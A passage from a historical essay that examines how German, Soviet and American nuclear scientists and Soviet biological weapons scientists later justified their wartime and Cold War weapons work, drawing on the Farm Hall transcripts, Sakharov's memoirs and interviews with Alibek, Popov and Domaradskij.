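The English wording also needs caution, because nobody has verified the translation and the site's editor rewrote parts of it. A shorter version of the same document, Bukovsky Archive's *19 December 1957 no number* (2016), differs from it in important ways. In one version, Landau says of the Soviet invasion of Hungary, "We decided to splash ourselves with blood", while in the other the sentence begins with "They". A reader of the "We" version might think he was counting himself among the guilty. The shorter version leaves out the remarks about weapons work, so it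 can't be used to check them. Kojevnikov translates the famous phrase as "scientific slave", probably because the Russian word *uchenyi* can mean either "learned" or "scientist". The translation probably conveys the general sense of Landau's remarks, but it isn't reliable enough to support an argument that depends on a single English word.

### Farm Hall, August 6 to 8

On the night of the Hiroshima bombing, Werner Heisenberg wondered aloud what Stalin was thinking and said that the Russians had "good men like Landau" who could make a bomb too. Heisenberg was the most prominent of the ten men who stayed at Farm Hall from July 1945 to January 1946. All of them except Max von Laue had worked on German uranium research.

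GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, part of an online collection of German historical documents, gives long excerpts from the original British translation. Before dinner on August 6, the British officer in charge told Otto Hahn, co-discoverer of nuclear fission, about the bomb. Hahn felt personally responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths and needed a lot of alcohol to calm down. At dinner Heisenberg refused to believe the news, but the nine o'clock broadcast convinced everyone.

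Within hours they were explaining why Germany had no bomb. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger physicist and Heisenberg's protégé, said that "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn replied that he did not believe it, though he was thankful that they had failed. Weizsäcker soon added that they had all been convinced the bomb could not be finished during the war. A little later he said that with an earlier start they might have had one in the winter of 1944–45, and then that they should stop making excuses and admit that they had not wanted to succeed. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because physicists who thought a bomb was out of reach would not have had to refuse to build one on principle.

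Heisenberg said that at the bottom of his heart he had been glad to be working on an "engine", meaning a reactor, and not a bomb. He also said that in 1942 he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. It would be odd for someone who objected to building a bomb to describe asking for the men to build it as morally courageous.

Erich Bagge, who had worked on separating uranium, contradicted Weizsäcker after most of the others had gone to bed. He recalled a meeting in Berlin in September 1939 at which everyone had said the work must be done at once. Weizsäcker replied that half of them had been against it. Bagge later told a colleague, Kurt Diebner, that it was absurd for Weizsäcker to say he had not wanted the project to succeed. It might be true of him, Bagge said, "but not for all of us".

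Walther Gerlach, who had run the program at the end of the war, went to his room and wept. He said he had taken the job to save German physics and German physicists. Like Landau, he justified his work as a form of protection, but for his profession rather than for himself. He also warned the others not to say in front of the English that they should have tried harder.

By the next morning Weizsäcker had a more flattering account of the German work. He told von Laue that it would be a long time before they could clear themselves with their own countrymen. He also said history would record that the Germans had developed a peaceful engine under Hitler while the Americans and the English had made "this ghastly weapon of war". But no German reactor ever sustained a chain reaction.

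On August 8 the group settled on a memorandum about their wartime work. *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Physics Today, 2022) quotes its claim that a bomb "did not appear feasible at the time" with what Germany had. The memorandum omits the attack on the Allies. Its wording suited men who feared angering Germans by claiming sabotage and alarming the British by claiming to have tried hard. All ten signed, von Laue with reservations.

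### The argument over the version

Von Laue later called the shared account the *Lesart*, or version of events. In a letter of 1959 he wrote that the group had developed it in table conversation after Hiroshima, with Weizsäcker leading and Heisenberg mostly silent. They said they had not wanted a bomb, either because it was impossible to make in time or because they simply did not want one. Von Laue recalled hearing nobody raise "any ethical point of view". This is hard to reconcile with Weizsäcker's "on principle" and with Hahn's talk of an inhuman weapon, which the microphones recorded on the first night. Von Laue may have meant only the table talk, or he may have forgotten the rest after fourteen years.

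The physicist Jeremy Bernstein and Heisenberg's biographer David Cassidy call the story self-serving. They point out in *Bomb Apologetics* that physicists cannot withhold a bomb on principle unless they know how to make one. At Farm Hall Heisenberg gave wildly different figures for how much uranium a bomb needed, and he told Hahn that he had never worked it out. Bernstein and Cassidy think the Germans had concluded that a bomb was not feasible in wartime, partly for sound economic reasons and partly because they overestimated the technical difficulties.

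The physicist Amand Lucas, in Europhysics News (2007), compares the story with what the men did during the war. In April 1939 Paul Harteck and an assistant wrote to the army's weapons office that nuclear physics would probably yield a far more powerful explosive, and that the first country to use it would have an unsurpassable advantage. In July 1940 Weizsäcker told the same office that a reactor could produce material for a bomb. In 1941 his institute filed a patent for one, and in 1942 Heisenberg described the possibility to senior Nazi officials. Lucas concludes that the *Lesart* was a deliberate rewriting of history. He suspects that it grew out of guilt over both Hiroshima and the regime the men had served.

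After his release, Heisenberg began to justify the German work as a response to the Allies. In a 1947 article, he wrote that the army had set up the uranium research because Britain and the United States might develop atomic weapons. Lucas calls this an inversion of the truth, because German scientists had alerted their own government to the possibility in 1939 and thought they were far ahead of the Allies.

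Other readers have drawn quite different conclusions from the transcripts. In 1993 the journalist Thomas Powers portrayed Heisenberg as having kept the bomb from Hitler. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose put him on a moral level with the worst Nazis. Mark Walker, whose 1989 history of the German program came out before the transcripts did, argued that officials and scientists alike expected to win the war before a bomb could be ready, and that the scientists did not conspire to prevent one. Walker's account fits the wartime papers best. Some of the men may well have been relieved not to have to build a bomb, but there is little sign that their relief slowed the work.

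Lucas calls the Farm Hall transcripts totally trustworthy, but Ryan Dahn is more careful in Physics Today. The British recorded on shellac discs, which they resurfaced and reused, so no recordings survive. They transcribed mainly the passages that showed how much the Germans knew about bombs, and summarized much of the rest. Except for a few passages, only the English translation is left. One of the most quoted exchanges, in which Heisenberg told Hahn that they had not wanted Hitler to win, exists only in the British officer's paraphrase.

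The physicists probably did not know about the microphones. When Diebner asked in July whether there might be any in the house, Heisenberg laughed and said the British were too old-fashioned for Gestapo methods. Gerlach's warning about the English would also make little sense if he thought they were already listening. But the physicists were still shaping what they said for one another, and by August 7 they were practicing what they would tell the newspapers.

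Some of them kept revising the story for decades. In 1957 Bagge and Diebner published extracts from Bagge's Farm Hall diary, altered to suggest that the Germans had never thought seriously about building a bomb. In the original, Bagge had complained that some of the best physicists did not "lift a finger" to help separate the uranium needed for a bomb. In 1994, two years after the transcripts became public, he still claimed that German physicists had "never discussed" building one.

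## Memoirs by atomic weapons scientists

The physicists at Farm Hall started revising their story within hours, but most of the atomic scientists who explained themselves in public waited decades. By then they had usually built a career or taken up a cause connected to the choice they were explaining. The fullest account is by Andrei Sakharov, who designed the first Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident. He never concluded that building the bomb was wrong, but in his *Memoirs* (1990) he tried to work out why he had committed himself to it so fully.

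### Why Sakharov joined

In June 1948 the Soviet government assigned a small group under Igor Tamm at the Lebedev Physics Institute in Moscow to work on a hydrogen bomb. The group included Sakharov, Tamm's 27-year-old former student, who had turned down the atomic project in 1946 and 1947 to stay in pure theory. This time, he wrote, "nobody bothered to ask my consent" (quoted in sakharov.space, *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb*). By August he had found the principle behind the first Soviet hydrogen bomb design.

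Sakharov did not use his lack of choice as an excuse. In an extract published in the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he says that the energy and absorption he brought to the task were his own. One reason for them was "the opportunity to do superb physics", but the main one was an "inner certainty that this work was indispensable", which he thought Tamm and the others shared. In an autobiographical essay of about 1973 in *The New York Review of Books*, he made the parity argument, writing that he had had no doubt that a Soviet superweapon was vital "for our country and for the balance of power throughout the world".

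Sakharov had spent the Second World War as an engineer in an arms factory. In 1948, although the Soviet Union was not at war with the United States, he felt like a soldier "in this scientific and technological war", as he put it in a passage from the American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb*. Kurchatov told the physicists that they were soldiers, and Sakharov believed he meant it. Sakharov could see that the work was "horrible and inhuman", but so was the war that had just ended. Thinking of himself as a soldier probably made this easier to live with, since soldiers leave the reasons for a war to other people.

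Stalin took a more practical view of scientists' motives. In his *Handwritten notes* of January 25, 1946, Kurchatov recorded Stalin saying that the state could let several thousand people live well and several thousand more "better than very well", with their own cars and dachas (country houses). The notes also record misgivings about whether some leading physicists, including Kapitsa, were working for the good of the motherland. Sakharov received a car and a dacha after the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test in 1953. He does not list them among his reasons for working on the bomb, and they can hardly have been reasons when he joined in 1948, but they may have made it harder for him to leave later.

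In the fall of 1948 a KGB general invited Sakharov to join the Communist Party. Sakharov declined, telling the general that he condemned the mass arrests and the brutal campaign against better-off peasants. According to sakharov.space, he wasn't punished because the project needed him too much. But when Beria personally asked him the next year to move to the secret weapons laboratory at Sarov, which the physicists called the Installation, he could not refuse.

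### Prisoners at the Installation

Sakharov moved to Sarov in March 1950. Prisoners had built the laboratories, the roads and the scientists' houses, and until 1953 he lived next to their camp. Every morning he saw "long gray lines of men in quilted jackets" pass his window with guard dogs behind them. He also recorded an escape by about fifty prisoners, whom three divisions of troops hunted down and killed. Afterward the authorities replaced the long-term convicts with people serving shorter sentences. When their terms ended, the state permanently exiled them to Magadan, in the far northeast, because they knew where the laboratories were. In an account quoted by The Moscow Times, Sakharov calls this exile merciless and completely illegal.

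When Stalin died in March 1953, Sakharov wrote to his wife that he was thinking of the great man's humanity. The memory soon embarrassed him. He explained in the *Memoirs* that he had already known a great deal about the arrests, torture and starvation, but had put so much of himself into the cause that he was "creating an illusory world to justify myself". This is about as clear a description of rationalization as any weapons scientist has left. However, he was describing his faith in Stalin and the Soviet state, and he continued to believe that the country had needed the bomb.

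### Fallout and the break with the authorities

In November 1955 the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb much more powerful than any it had tested before. The shock wave buried a soldier in a trench and brought down a ceiling on a little girl, and both died. At the banquet that evening Andrei Sakharov, one of the bomb's designers, proposed a toast, hoping that their devices would always explode as successfully, but "never over cities". Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the military director of the test, answered with an obscene joke about an old man at prayer, implying that the scientists should make the weapon and leave it to others to aim it. Sakharov wrote that he felt as if someone had lashed him with a whip. He had always known that the Party and the generals would decide how to use the bomb, but until then only in the abstract.

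He did not hold himself personally responsible for the two deaths, but he "could not escape a feeling of complicity". He then estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would kill up to 10,000 people over the next five thousand years, assuming that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm.

Sakharov's attempts to stop the tests mostly failed. Kurchatov flew to Yalta in 1958 to argue the case with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, but failed to persuade him. In July 1961, when Khrushchev told the scientists to prepare for new tests, Sakharov passed him a note of protest. Khrushchev replied publicly at dinner that Sakharov should make his bombs and "leave politics to us". Sakharov then went back to the Installation and directed work on the most powerful bomb ever tested, though he cut its yield from 100 megatons to about half that to reduce the fallout.

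In 1962 the ministry planned a large test that Sakharov thought technically useless. He telephoned the minister and threatened to resign. "We're not holding you by the throat," the minister replied. The test went ahead, and Sakharov stayed. The reply suggests that he was free to leave by then, whatever had been true under Beria. He seems to have stayed partly because he thought he could do more good from inside, and he had some grounds for this. That same year he took the minister a proposal to ban all tests except underground ones, which avoided the dispute over how to monitor underground tests. The 1963 treaty did this, and Sakharov thought his proposal might have helped.

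The authorities punished Sakharov for his dissent in stages. After he defended arrested dissidents in a letter to the government, his superiors demoted him and cut his pay by nearly half, according to an extract from his memoirs in Time's *Sakharov*. In 1968 his essay on peace and intellectual freedom appeared abroad, and that summer the authorities took him off secret work. From 1980 he spent nearly seven years in exile in the closed city of Gorky.

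### What the parity argument can justify

By 1948 the United States had had atomic bombs for three years and the Soviet Union had none, so the parity argument held for the atomic bomb, but nobody had a hydrogen bomb. Soviet intelligence knew that Americans were working on one, and the first Soviet design started from espionage, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Sakharov, Andrei Dmitriyevich*. Spies could not tell Moscow that the stolen design was poor, because the Americans themselves did not realize it until 1950. No American president ordered a full program until Truman did in January 1950, nineteen months after Tamm's group began. For the hydrogen bomb, the argument Sakharov remembered as one about balance was a race argument about a weapon that the other side was only studying, though he had no way of knowing this.

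Before either country had a hydrogen bomb, scientists in both could believe that the other was about to get one, and each country's work gave the other some evidence for that belief. After the American test of November 1952 and the Soviet test of August 1953, scientists in both countries could point to a bomb the other had tested. Sakharov wrote that his position in those years was "practically a mirror image" of Edward Teller's, and that one only had to substitute USSR for USA.

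Both sides could argue that their own restraint would have achieved nothing, and both may have been right. Sakharov thought that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness and continued with the Soviet bomb. This supports Teller's case for the American bomb more than Sakharov's own case for the Soviet one. Soviet restraint would probably have achieved nothing either, because Truman made his decision without knowing about Tamm's group. Sakharov also wrote that the balance between the two sides may have helped to prevent a third world war, but that he was "not at all sure", and that nobody in the project had asked about this at the time.

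Even if the parity argument is sound, it justifies only what a country needs to deter its rival. It does not justify the duplicate test of 1962, and it is hard to see how it could justify a 50-megaton bomb. Nor does it justify fallout on people in countries that had no part in the contest, or the use of prisoners at Sarov. It also assumes that the scientist's own state ought to be as strong as its rival. Sakharov first saw the Soviet state as a prototype for all countries, then as one flawed government among others, and finally as something closer to a cancer cell. The parity argument fits the middle view best, because someone who thinks one of the two states is a cancer can want a balance of terror to prevent war, but hardly for its own sake.

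### Bethe, Oppenheimer and the American hydrogen bomb

American scientists, unlike Soviet scientists, had the chance to argue about the hydrogen bomb before their government decided to build it. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, an advisory committee that Oppenheimer chaired recommended against a crash program, on technical and moral grounds. Oppenheimer and five other members rejected the argument that the United States had to race the Soviet Union. They wrote that building the weapon would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that if the Soviets used theirs, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed inviting other nations to join in a pledge not to develop the weapon, since a test by any country that broke the pledge would probably be detectable. Truman overruled the committee three months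 later.

Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, agreed with the committee. In the second part of *The Day after Trinity*, a documentary about Oppenheimer, he recalls reacting to Hiroshima first with fulfillment, then with shock, and then with the thought that "it shouldn't be done again". He turned down Teller's invitation to work on the hydrogen bomb and argued against it publicly in 1950. He began to help after the Korean War broke out that June, and did more after Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951.

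Bethe later said that Korea had made conflict with the communist countries look dangerously close, that someone else would do the work if he did not, and that he might be a force for disarmament if he was at Los Alamos. He also said that he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist. His hope of promoting disarmament is a better justification than the argument that he was replaceable. Another physicist might well have done his calculations, but probably would not have argued as hard for arms control afterward, as Bethe did for decades. Sakharov seems to have stayed at the Installation for much the same reason. But this reasoning can excuse almost any amount of weapons work, because a scientist can always hope to have influence later.

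Oppenheimer gave the best-known statement of curiosity as a motive in 1954, at the hearing that ended with the Atomic Energy Commission refusing to restore his security clearance. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he testified, and people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He said this had happened with the atomic bomb, which nobody had opposed making, and that the debates were about what to do with it afterward. The Chicago petitions are consistent with his account.

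Still, Oppenheimer made the remark while defending himself against charges that included opposing the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds. It helped him to say that the 1949 design had been bad and that the 1951 design was so sweet that nobody could argue with it, because this presented his change of mind as a technical judgment. His committee's 1949 report shows that his reasons for opposing the bomb had not been only technical.

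Others who had nothing to gain by saying so described the same pull. The physicist Freeman Dyson says in the film that he had felt the "glitter of nuclear weapons" and that it is irresistible to a scientist. Sakharov denied that physics was his main motive, saying he could easily have found another problem to amuse him. Readers of his memoirs have doubted this. A reviewer in Physics Today (1990) found deep nostalgia in the pages on his scientific work. In *Patriotic Work*, in the London Review of Books, the biologist Max Perutz called him "blindly and obsessively absorbed" in what Sakharov himself had described as a theoretician's paradise. But in 1946 and 1947 curiosity had kept him out of the atomic project, because the physics he liked best was elsewhere, which supports his denial. Curiosity probably explains how hard he worked on the hydrogen bomb better than it explains why he thought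 the work was right.

### Why so few left in 1945

Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos when he learned that Germany had given up on a bomb, spent years wondering why his colleagues had not done the same. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, he describes their reasons. The one he heard most often was scientific curiosity: they wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others were willing to put off that debate until peace came, because the bomb might save many American lives by ending the war with Japan. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped once Germany was no longer pursuing a bomb, but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers. Rotblat thought that all of these scientists had a social conscience, but that they were a minority. Most scientists, in his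 view, had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

Rotblat's classification of his colleagues' motives is the most useful by anyone from the project, but it was not based on a survey. After he said he wanted to leave, security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons, so he relied on earlier conversations and much later ones. He had left by Christmas 1944 and did not see the last seven months of work. His view that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work was used is also hard to reconcile with the Chicago poll, in which most voters wanted a demonstration before full use of the bomb. However, few people at Los Alamos were asked for their opinion, as the Chicago scientists had been.

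In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat says that in 1939 he told himself the Allies needed a bomb only to keep Hitler from using one, and that this argument allowed him "to still my conscience". According to Underwood's biography *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he later saw that the argument was false because Hitler would have used the bomb whatever the consequences. In the 1985 essay, Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in the same situation.

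Robert Wilson, who headed a research division at Los Alamos, had been a pacifist before the war and gave up his clearance after it. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's transcript of the first part of the film *Day After Trinity*, he says that he should have walked away when Germany fell, given everything he believed in, and that he cannot understand why he did not. His best answer is that leaving "simply was not in the air", as though they had all been programmed to do one thing and did it like automatons. Oppenheimer's brother Frank, also a physicist there, remembers that nobody slowed down after Germany's surrender, even though most of the fervor for the bomb had been antifascist. He says they kept going because the machinery had caught them and they were anxious to make the bomb work, not because they understood what it would mean for Japan.

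Wilson also says that he knew of nobody who left at the time. Yet Rotblat had worked in Wilson's cyclotron group, according to the CERN Courier. He left more than four months before Germany surrendered, and agreed to explain his departure by saying that he was worried about his wife in Poland. If other scientists were not thinking about leaving, one reason is that security officers had kept the only example quiet.

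Wilson organized a meeting on what the bomb would mean for civilization, although Oppenheimer tried to talk him out of it. Oppenheimer came anyway and, by Wilson's account, dominated it. He argued that the founders of the United Nations ought to know that such a weapon was possible, so that they would not plan the peace in ignorance. The group agreed and went back to work as hard as it could. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, Wilson calls this argument "the rationalization". Like the German threat, it ceased to be a reason to continue before the bomb was tested. Delegates in San Francisco signed the United Nations Charter on June 26, 1945, three weeks before the first test, but the work at Los Alamos went on.

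### Checking memoirs against other records

Wilson's two accounts of that meeting show how much a sincere witness's account can change. In the film, 30 to 50 people attend, and the meeting takes place after Germany's surrender. In the interview, about 20 people meet in a very cold building, sometime between January and April 1945. The earlier date fits the argument better, since the San Francisco conference opened on April 25. The film may place the meeting later because it makes a sadder story, in which the scientists continue after their enemy has given up.

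A writer's later politics can affect what he leaves out. In the version of his 1961 note to Khrushchev on sakharov.space, Sakharov warns that new tests would harm Soviet interests by letting the Americans improve their weapons. In his essay of about 1973, when he was a dissident writing for readers abroad, he quotes the note as mentioning only damage to the test-ban talks and a new arms race. He may have left out the warning because he was quoting from memory. But the appeal to Soviet advantage, though natural in a note to Khrushchev, was awkward for a peace campaigner to have written.

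A document from the time supports Sakharov's recollection that he was politically independent before he became famous for it. In August 1955 the Installation's director signed a report that praised him as a scientist but complained about his politics, citing his refusal to stand for the local council. Sakharov traced the change in his thinking to a toast three months later.

Rotblat's memoir is harder to confirm. He wrote that at a dinner at Los Alamos in March 1944, Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, and that this came as a "disagreeable shock". Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, finds the remark plausible but a little "too perfect". In a comment on the post, Groves's biographer Stan Norris checked the story against Groves's appointment book, which places him at Los Alamos on March 1–3 and March 25–29. Norris thinks the second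 visit more likely, because Rotblat had only just arrived in the country at the end of February. The dinner could therefore have taken place when Rotblat said it did, but the book cannot show what Groves said there. Rotblat also stayed for another eight months, and in his later interview for the National Security Archive he attributed his departure entirely to the news about Germany and did not mention the dinner.

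By 1985 Rotblat had spent almost thirty years leading the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss disarmament. The 1944 dinner remark he recalled, that the bomb was really meant for Moscow, suited that work very well. He also told readers that he was leaving out personal matters, and that "their exclusion does not mean that they are unimportant". *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that some of his papers are inconsistent with parts of his account. None of this shows that he invented the dinner, but it makes the remark weak evidence for why he left the Manhattan Project, and even weaker evidence for the bomb's purpose.

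## Interviews with Soviet biological weapons scientists

Unlike Sakharov, who knew from the start that he was working on a bomb, most of the Soviet biologists who worked on germ weapons learned what the work was for only after they had taken a job and signed a secrecy pledge. Three of them have explained at length why they took part. Ken Alibek, an army doctor from Kazakhstan, rose to be first deputy chief of Biopreparat and fled to the United States in 1992. Sergei Popov, a biochemist, made artificial genes at Vector, the program's virus institute in Siberia, then worked at Obolensk, its bacterial institute south of Moscow, and left for England in 1992. Igor Domaradskij, a plague specialist who helped to plan the program's research, stayed in Moscow and wrote a memoir.

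### Four levels of access

In a November 2000 interview, Popov explained how the program revealed its purpose to scientists level by level. Lieberman (2004), a US senator, reprinted the interview in a statement to a Senate committee. The first level had an "open legend", in which the work was purely academic and no weapons program existed. The second had a "closed legend", in which the program was strictly defensive. At the third level, scientists learned that the work was offensive and saw an outline of some projects. At the fourth, they learned the purpose of particular weapons programs and how some of them fitted together. Smithson describes the same system and adds that scientists signed a secrecy undertaking at every level. Popov reached the third level early and read fourth-level papers only once.

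A recruit studying how a virus causes disease had nothing to justify. Superiors who later told the recruit the secret also supplied a justification, that the Soviet Union needed protection from an aggressive American program. Accepting this meant accepting that the work had to be secret because of the Americans. At the third level of access, scientists learned that the work was not defensive, but the Americans were still the enemy, so they could argue that the Soviet Union had to match them. By the fourth, scientists were mostly thinking about whether a given project would work.

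Alibek had access to nearly everything in the program. In his memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), he recalls a 1988 meeting with three colonels about arming missiles with disease agents. "I don't remember giving a moment's thought" to having just sketched a plan to kill millions of people, he writes. The official vocabulary probably made it easier not to think about this. The weapons were "products", the Ministry of Defense was "the Customer", and the whole subject was "special problems". The psychologist Albert Bandura counts such euphemisms as a form of moral disengagement, his term for the ways people switch off their own moral standards.

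Popov said that people became involved "step by step, in such a way that there is no way back". With each step, a scientist knew more secrets the KGB wanted to contain and had done more work that outside employers could not judge because it was secret. A scientist who balked at the third level also had to explain, at least privately, why they had spent years at the second.

Although Smithson conducted many interviews, she cites only Popov, Alibek and a book by the journalist David Hoffman as evidence for this system of levels. Alibek's own recruitment shows that not everyone moved up the levels in order.

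### "The Americans are lying"

In April 1975, when Alibek was 25, a man came to his medical institute in Tomsk and offered him secret work that had "something to do with biological defense". Alibek assumed this was not the whole truth, but he was "too flattered by his attention to care". The man had mentioned the Council of Ministers, the highest Soviet government body, and Alibek expected a post in Moscow. He was instead ordered to a plant in Omutninsk, in western Russia.

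There Alibek signed forms stating that the research was for defensive purposes. Then a KGB officer told him that an international treaty banned biological weapons, that the United States had also signed it, and that "we believe that the Americans are lying". Alibek said he believed it too. The interview lasted five minutes, and he writes that no official ever raised a question of ethics with him again.

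The officer's reason is inconsistent with the forms. The treaty allows defensive research, so a scientist doing only that would not need to be told that the Americans were cheating. The remark makes sense as an excuse for breaking the treaty, and Alibek, who had already seen through the recruiter, could have noticed this.

He had also found a stronger argument as a student, while writing a paper on an outbreak of disease before the Battle of Stalingrad. He concluded that Soviet troops had caused the outbreak deliberately, and his professor told him never to mention the idea again. Whether or not he was right, he came away thinking that the moral case for using any weapon against an enemy bent on annihilation was irrefutable. Germany was such an enemy in 1942, but the argument applied in 1975 only if the United States could be seen as one too.

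Popov's superiors always told him that the Americans had an offensive program. "It was an official statement and no one doubted it," he said. But in the same interview he said he began to suspect otherwise when he visited England in 1979. He went home and stayed in the program until it was collapsing. His belief in an American program may explain why he accepted the work in the 1970s, but it explains much less about why he stayed in the 1980s.

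### Genetics under military protection

Popov and Domaradskij both spoke more warmly about science than about defending the country. Popov remembered "freedom, adventure, excitement" at Vector, where he soon had a department of 50 or 60 people. Domaradskij said he joined to "do science". Many weapons scientists have given curiosity as a reason, but Soviet biologists had stronger grounds for it than most because the state had suppressed genetics. From the 1930s the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with Stalin's support, treated genetics as a bourgeois error. Geneticists who disagreed went to prison camps or suffered public humiliation, and journals could not safely publish their work. Lysenko's influence lasted long after Stalin's death.

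In the early 1970s, Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told the Ministry of Defense that new Western techniques for altering genes could produce better weapons and that the country was falling behind. Alibek says the generals were skeptical because they wanted weapons that exploded, and that Ovchinnikov prevailed partly by giving private lectures to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) says that bioscientists chose to "play the military card" to bring genetic engineering into Soviet science.

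The arms-race argument came partly from scientists who wanted laboratories. This badly weakens the replaceability argument for senior scientists. An ordinary microbiologist could say that someone else would do the work, but Ovchinnikov persuaded the state to order it. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* also lists a small group of senior Academy scientists among those responsible for continuing the program.

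In September 1969 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson used the same kind of access for the opposite purpose, sending a memorandum to his friend Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. He argued that the United States would be safer without biological weapons, partly because an American program would pioneer technology that would leak out. The New York Review of Books credits the memorandum with helping to bring about Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons two months later.

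Domaradskij said he entered the program "with his eyes open". He had spent 23 years in the Soviet network of anti-plague institutes. That work was defensive, but the genetic technique he used in Rostov to develop a plague vaccine later served weapons research. In 1975 he and Viktor Zhdanov, a virologist famous for starting the world campaign to eradicate smallpox, drew up the plan to modernize the weapons. He insisted that they thought of themselves as making "strains, not weapons", and he never accepted that one kind of weapon was more humane than another.

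The journalist Wendy Orent, who worked on the English version of Igor Domaradskij's memoir, visited him in Russia and wrote about it in *Return to Obolensk*, a chapter on the website of the bookseller Powell's. He showed her the woods where he had first considered the moral side of his work while cross-country skiing. She asked what he had thought, and he answered, with his son-in-law translating, that it had not given him insomnia and that they were "just thoughts". When she asked what he would do differently, he said he would have run the laboratory better.

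His lasting grievance was the lack of credit for his work. Around 1978 his team discovered where the plague bacterium carries most of the genes that make it dangerous, but secrecy kept him from publishing. American researchers published the same discovery in 1981. The program let him work on modern genetics but kept him from earning the reputation that such work would normally bring.

"Strains, not weapons" is a weak defense for someone who knew as much as Domaradskij did. The military rejected strains that killed too slowly, and he looked for ways to meet its requirements. An organism is different from a finished weapon, and other people did the later stages, but the defense would have been more justified coming from a junior colleague at the first or second level.

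### Pay, closed cities and fear

By the late 1980s, Alibek's two salaries together matched a government minister's. He valued the status more, since he was a Kazakh in a system that gave few privileges to non-Russians. Domaradskij could buy fruit, coffee and even caviar at a special grocery while other people stood in line for bread. These rewards probably did more to keep scientists in the program than to recruit them. Sakharov, similarly, received his car and dacha after he had designed his bomb.

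The program's scientists lived in remote places that did not appear on maps. Planners made Obolensk look like a sanatorium, with volleyball courts for American satellites to photograph. When Popov traveled inside the country, he had to return to the laboratory by a set time, and he went abroad only once. Smithson calls the scientists "psychologically jailed". They had no free press or independent parliament to go to, and special courts handled legal matters involving the program. The chemist Vil Mirzayanov told newspapers what he knew about chemical weapons only in 1991, as the Soviet state was collapsing.

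Scientists who could not travel also had little chance to check the official story about the Americans. Popov's doubts began on his one foreign trip. But seeing the West did not always make a scientist give up the work. Zhdanov traveled widely there and mixed with Western scientists, yet he remained head of the program's scientific council for years.

Domaradskij had more cause than most people to fear the state. His grandfather died in a Stalinist prison camp, and the police had shot plague scientists of the previous generation. But he refused to live at Obolensk, and he fought constantly with Nikolai Urakov, the general who ran it. In 1987 their superiors separated them, and he later left Biopreparat. It was therefore possible to leave in the late 1980s without going to prison. A young laboratory worker might have found it much harder, since Domaradskij was senior and his superiors wanted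 the quarrel to end.

Smithson writes that many scientists objected to the work but felt unable to quit, citing one interview with Popov. This may well be true, since she has spoken to many others, but it is not yet strong evidence that most of them acted under duress. The threats were vague, and the people who describe them did not try to resign until the KGB was losing control.

### The doctor's oath

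In *Biohazard*, Alibek writes that his government saw no contradiction between a doctor's oath to preserve life and "our preparations for mass murder", and that for a long time he didn't either.

By 2001 his main regret was breaking his medical oath. In NOVA's *Interviews with Biowarriors*, he says that he probably had no right to do the work "because I'm a physician", and that he could not accuse a chemist or biologist who had never taken such an oath. An oath may make a doctor's conduct worse, but chemists and biologists also have reason not to prepare the deaths of millions.

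He also says there that he tried not to be involved and failed. Perhaps he did try at the beginning, but what followed is hard to reconcile with wanting to leave. In the same conversation he recalls being "a little disappointed" in 1986 that the plant he commanded could not produce more, and two years later he became the youngest first deputy chief in Biopreparat's history.

The interview also includes Bill Patrick, who worked on the American program at Camp Detrick and later debriefed Alibek for the US government. Patrick said he had worked "without any qualms". He thought it was patriotic to have such weapons available for a response, though in retrospect he thought it was probably good that Nixon ended the program. He and Alibek could both cite a rival superpower, but Patrick's program was not breaking a treaty that his country had joined, and it stopped when the president ordered it to.

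### What a scientist could have known

Soviet leaders approved a major expansion of their biological weapons program at the end of 1971, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center, a few months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Nixon had ended the American offensive program in 1969, but superiors told a new recruit in 1975 that the Soviet work was a defense against an American offensive program.

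The recruits could not easily verify this. Nixon's announcement was public, and Alibek says that people in the Soviet program knew of it. But the treaty had no inspectors, and anyone who knew that the Soviet Union had signed it and was cheating could see that a signature proved little. The Soviet government also spent decades accusing the United States of using or developing germ weapons. According to a study summary from CISSM, a security research center at the University of Maryland, no other country had ever run such a campaign, and parts of it lasted well over a decade.

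*Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes how American intelligence used a double agent, the Soviet general Dmitri Polyakov, to feed Moscow false reports that the United States had kept a secret biological weapons program. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, quoted in Bangor Daily News, think the false belief may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work. The new Soviet program was already under way by the end of 1971, so the deception probably enlarged it rather than started it. Some of what Soviet officers told their scientists about America may have come from these false reports.

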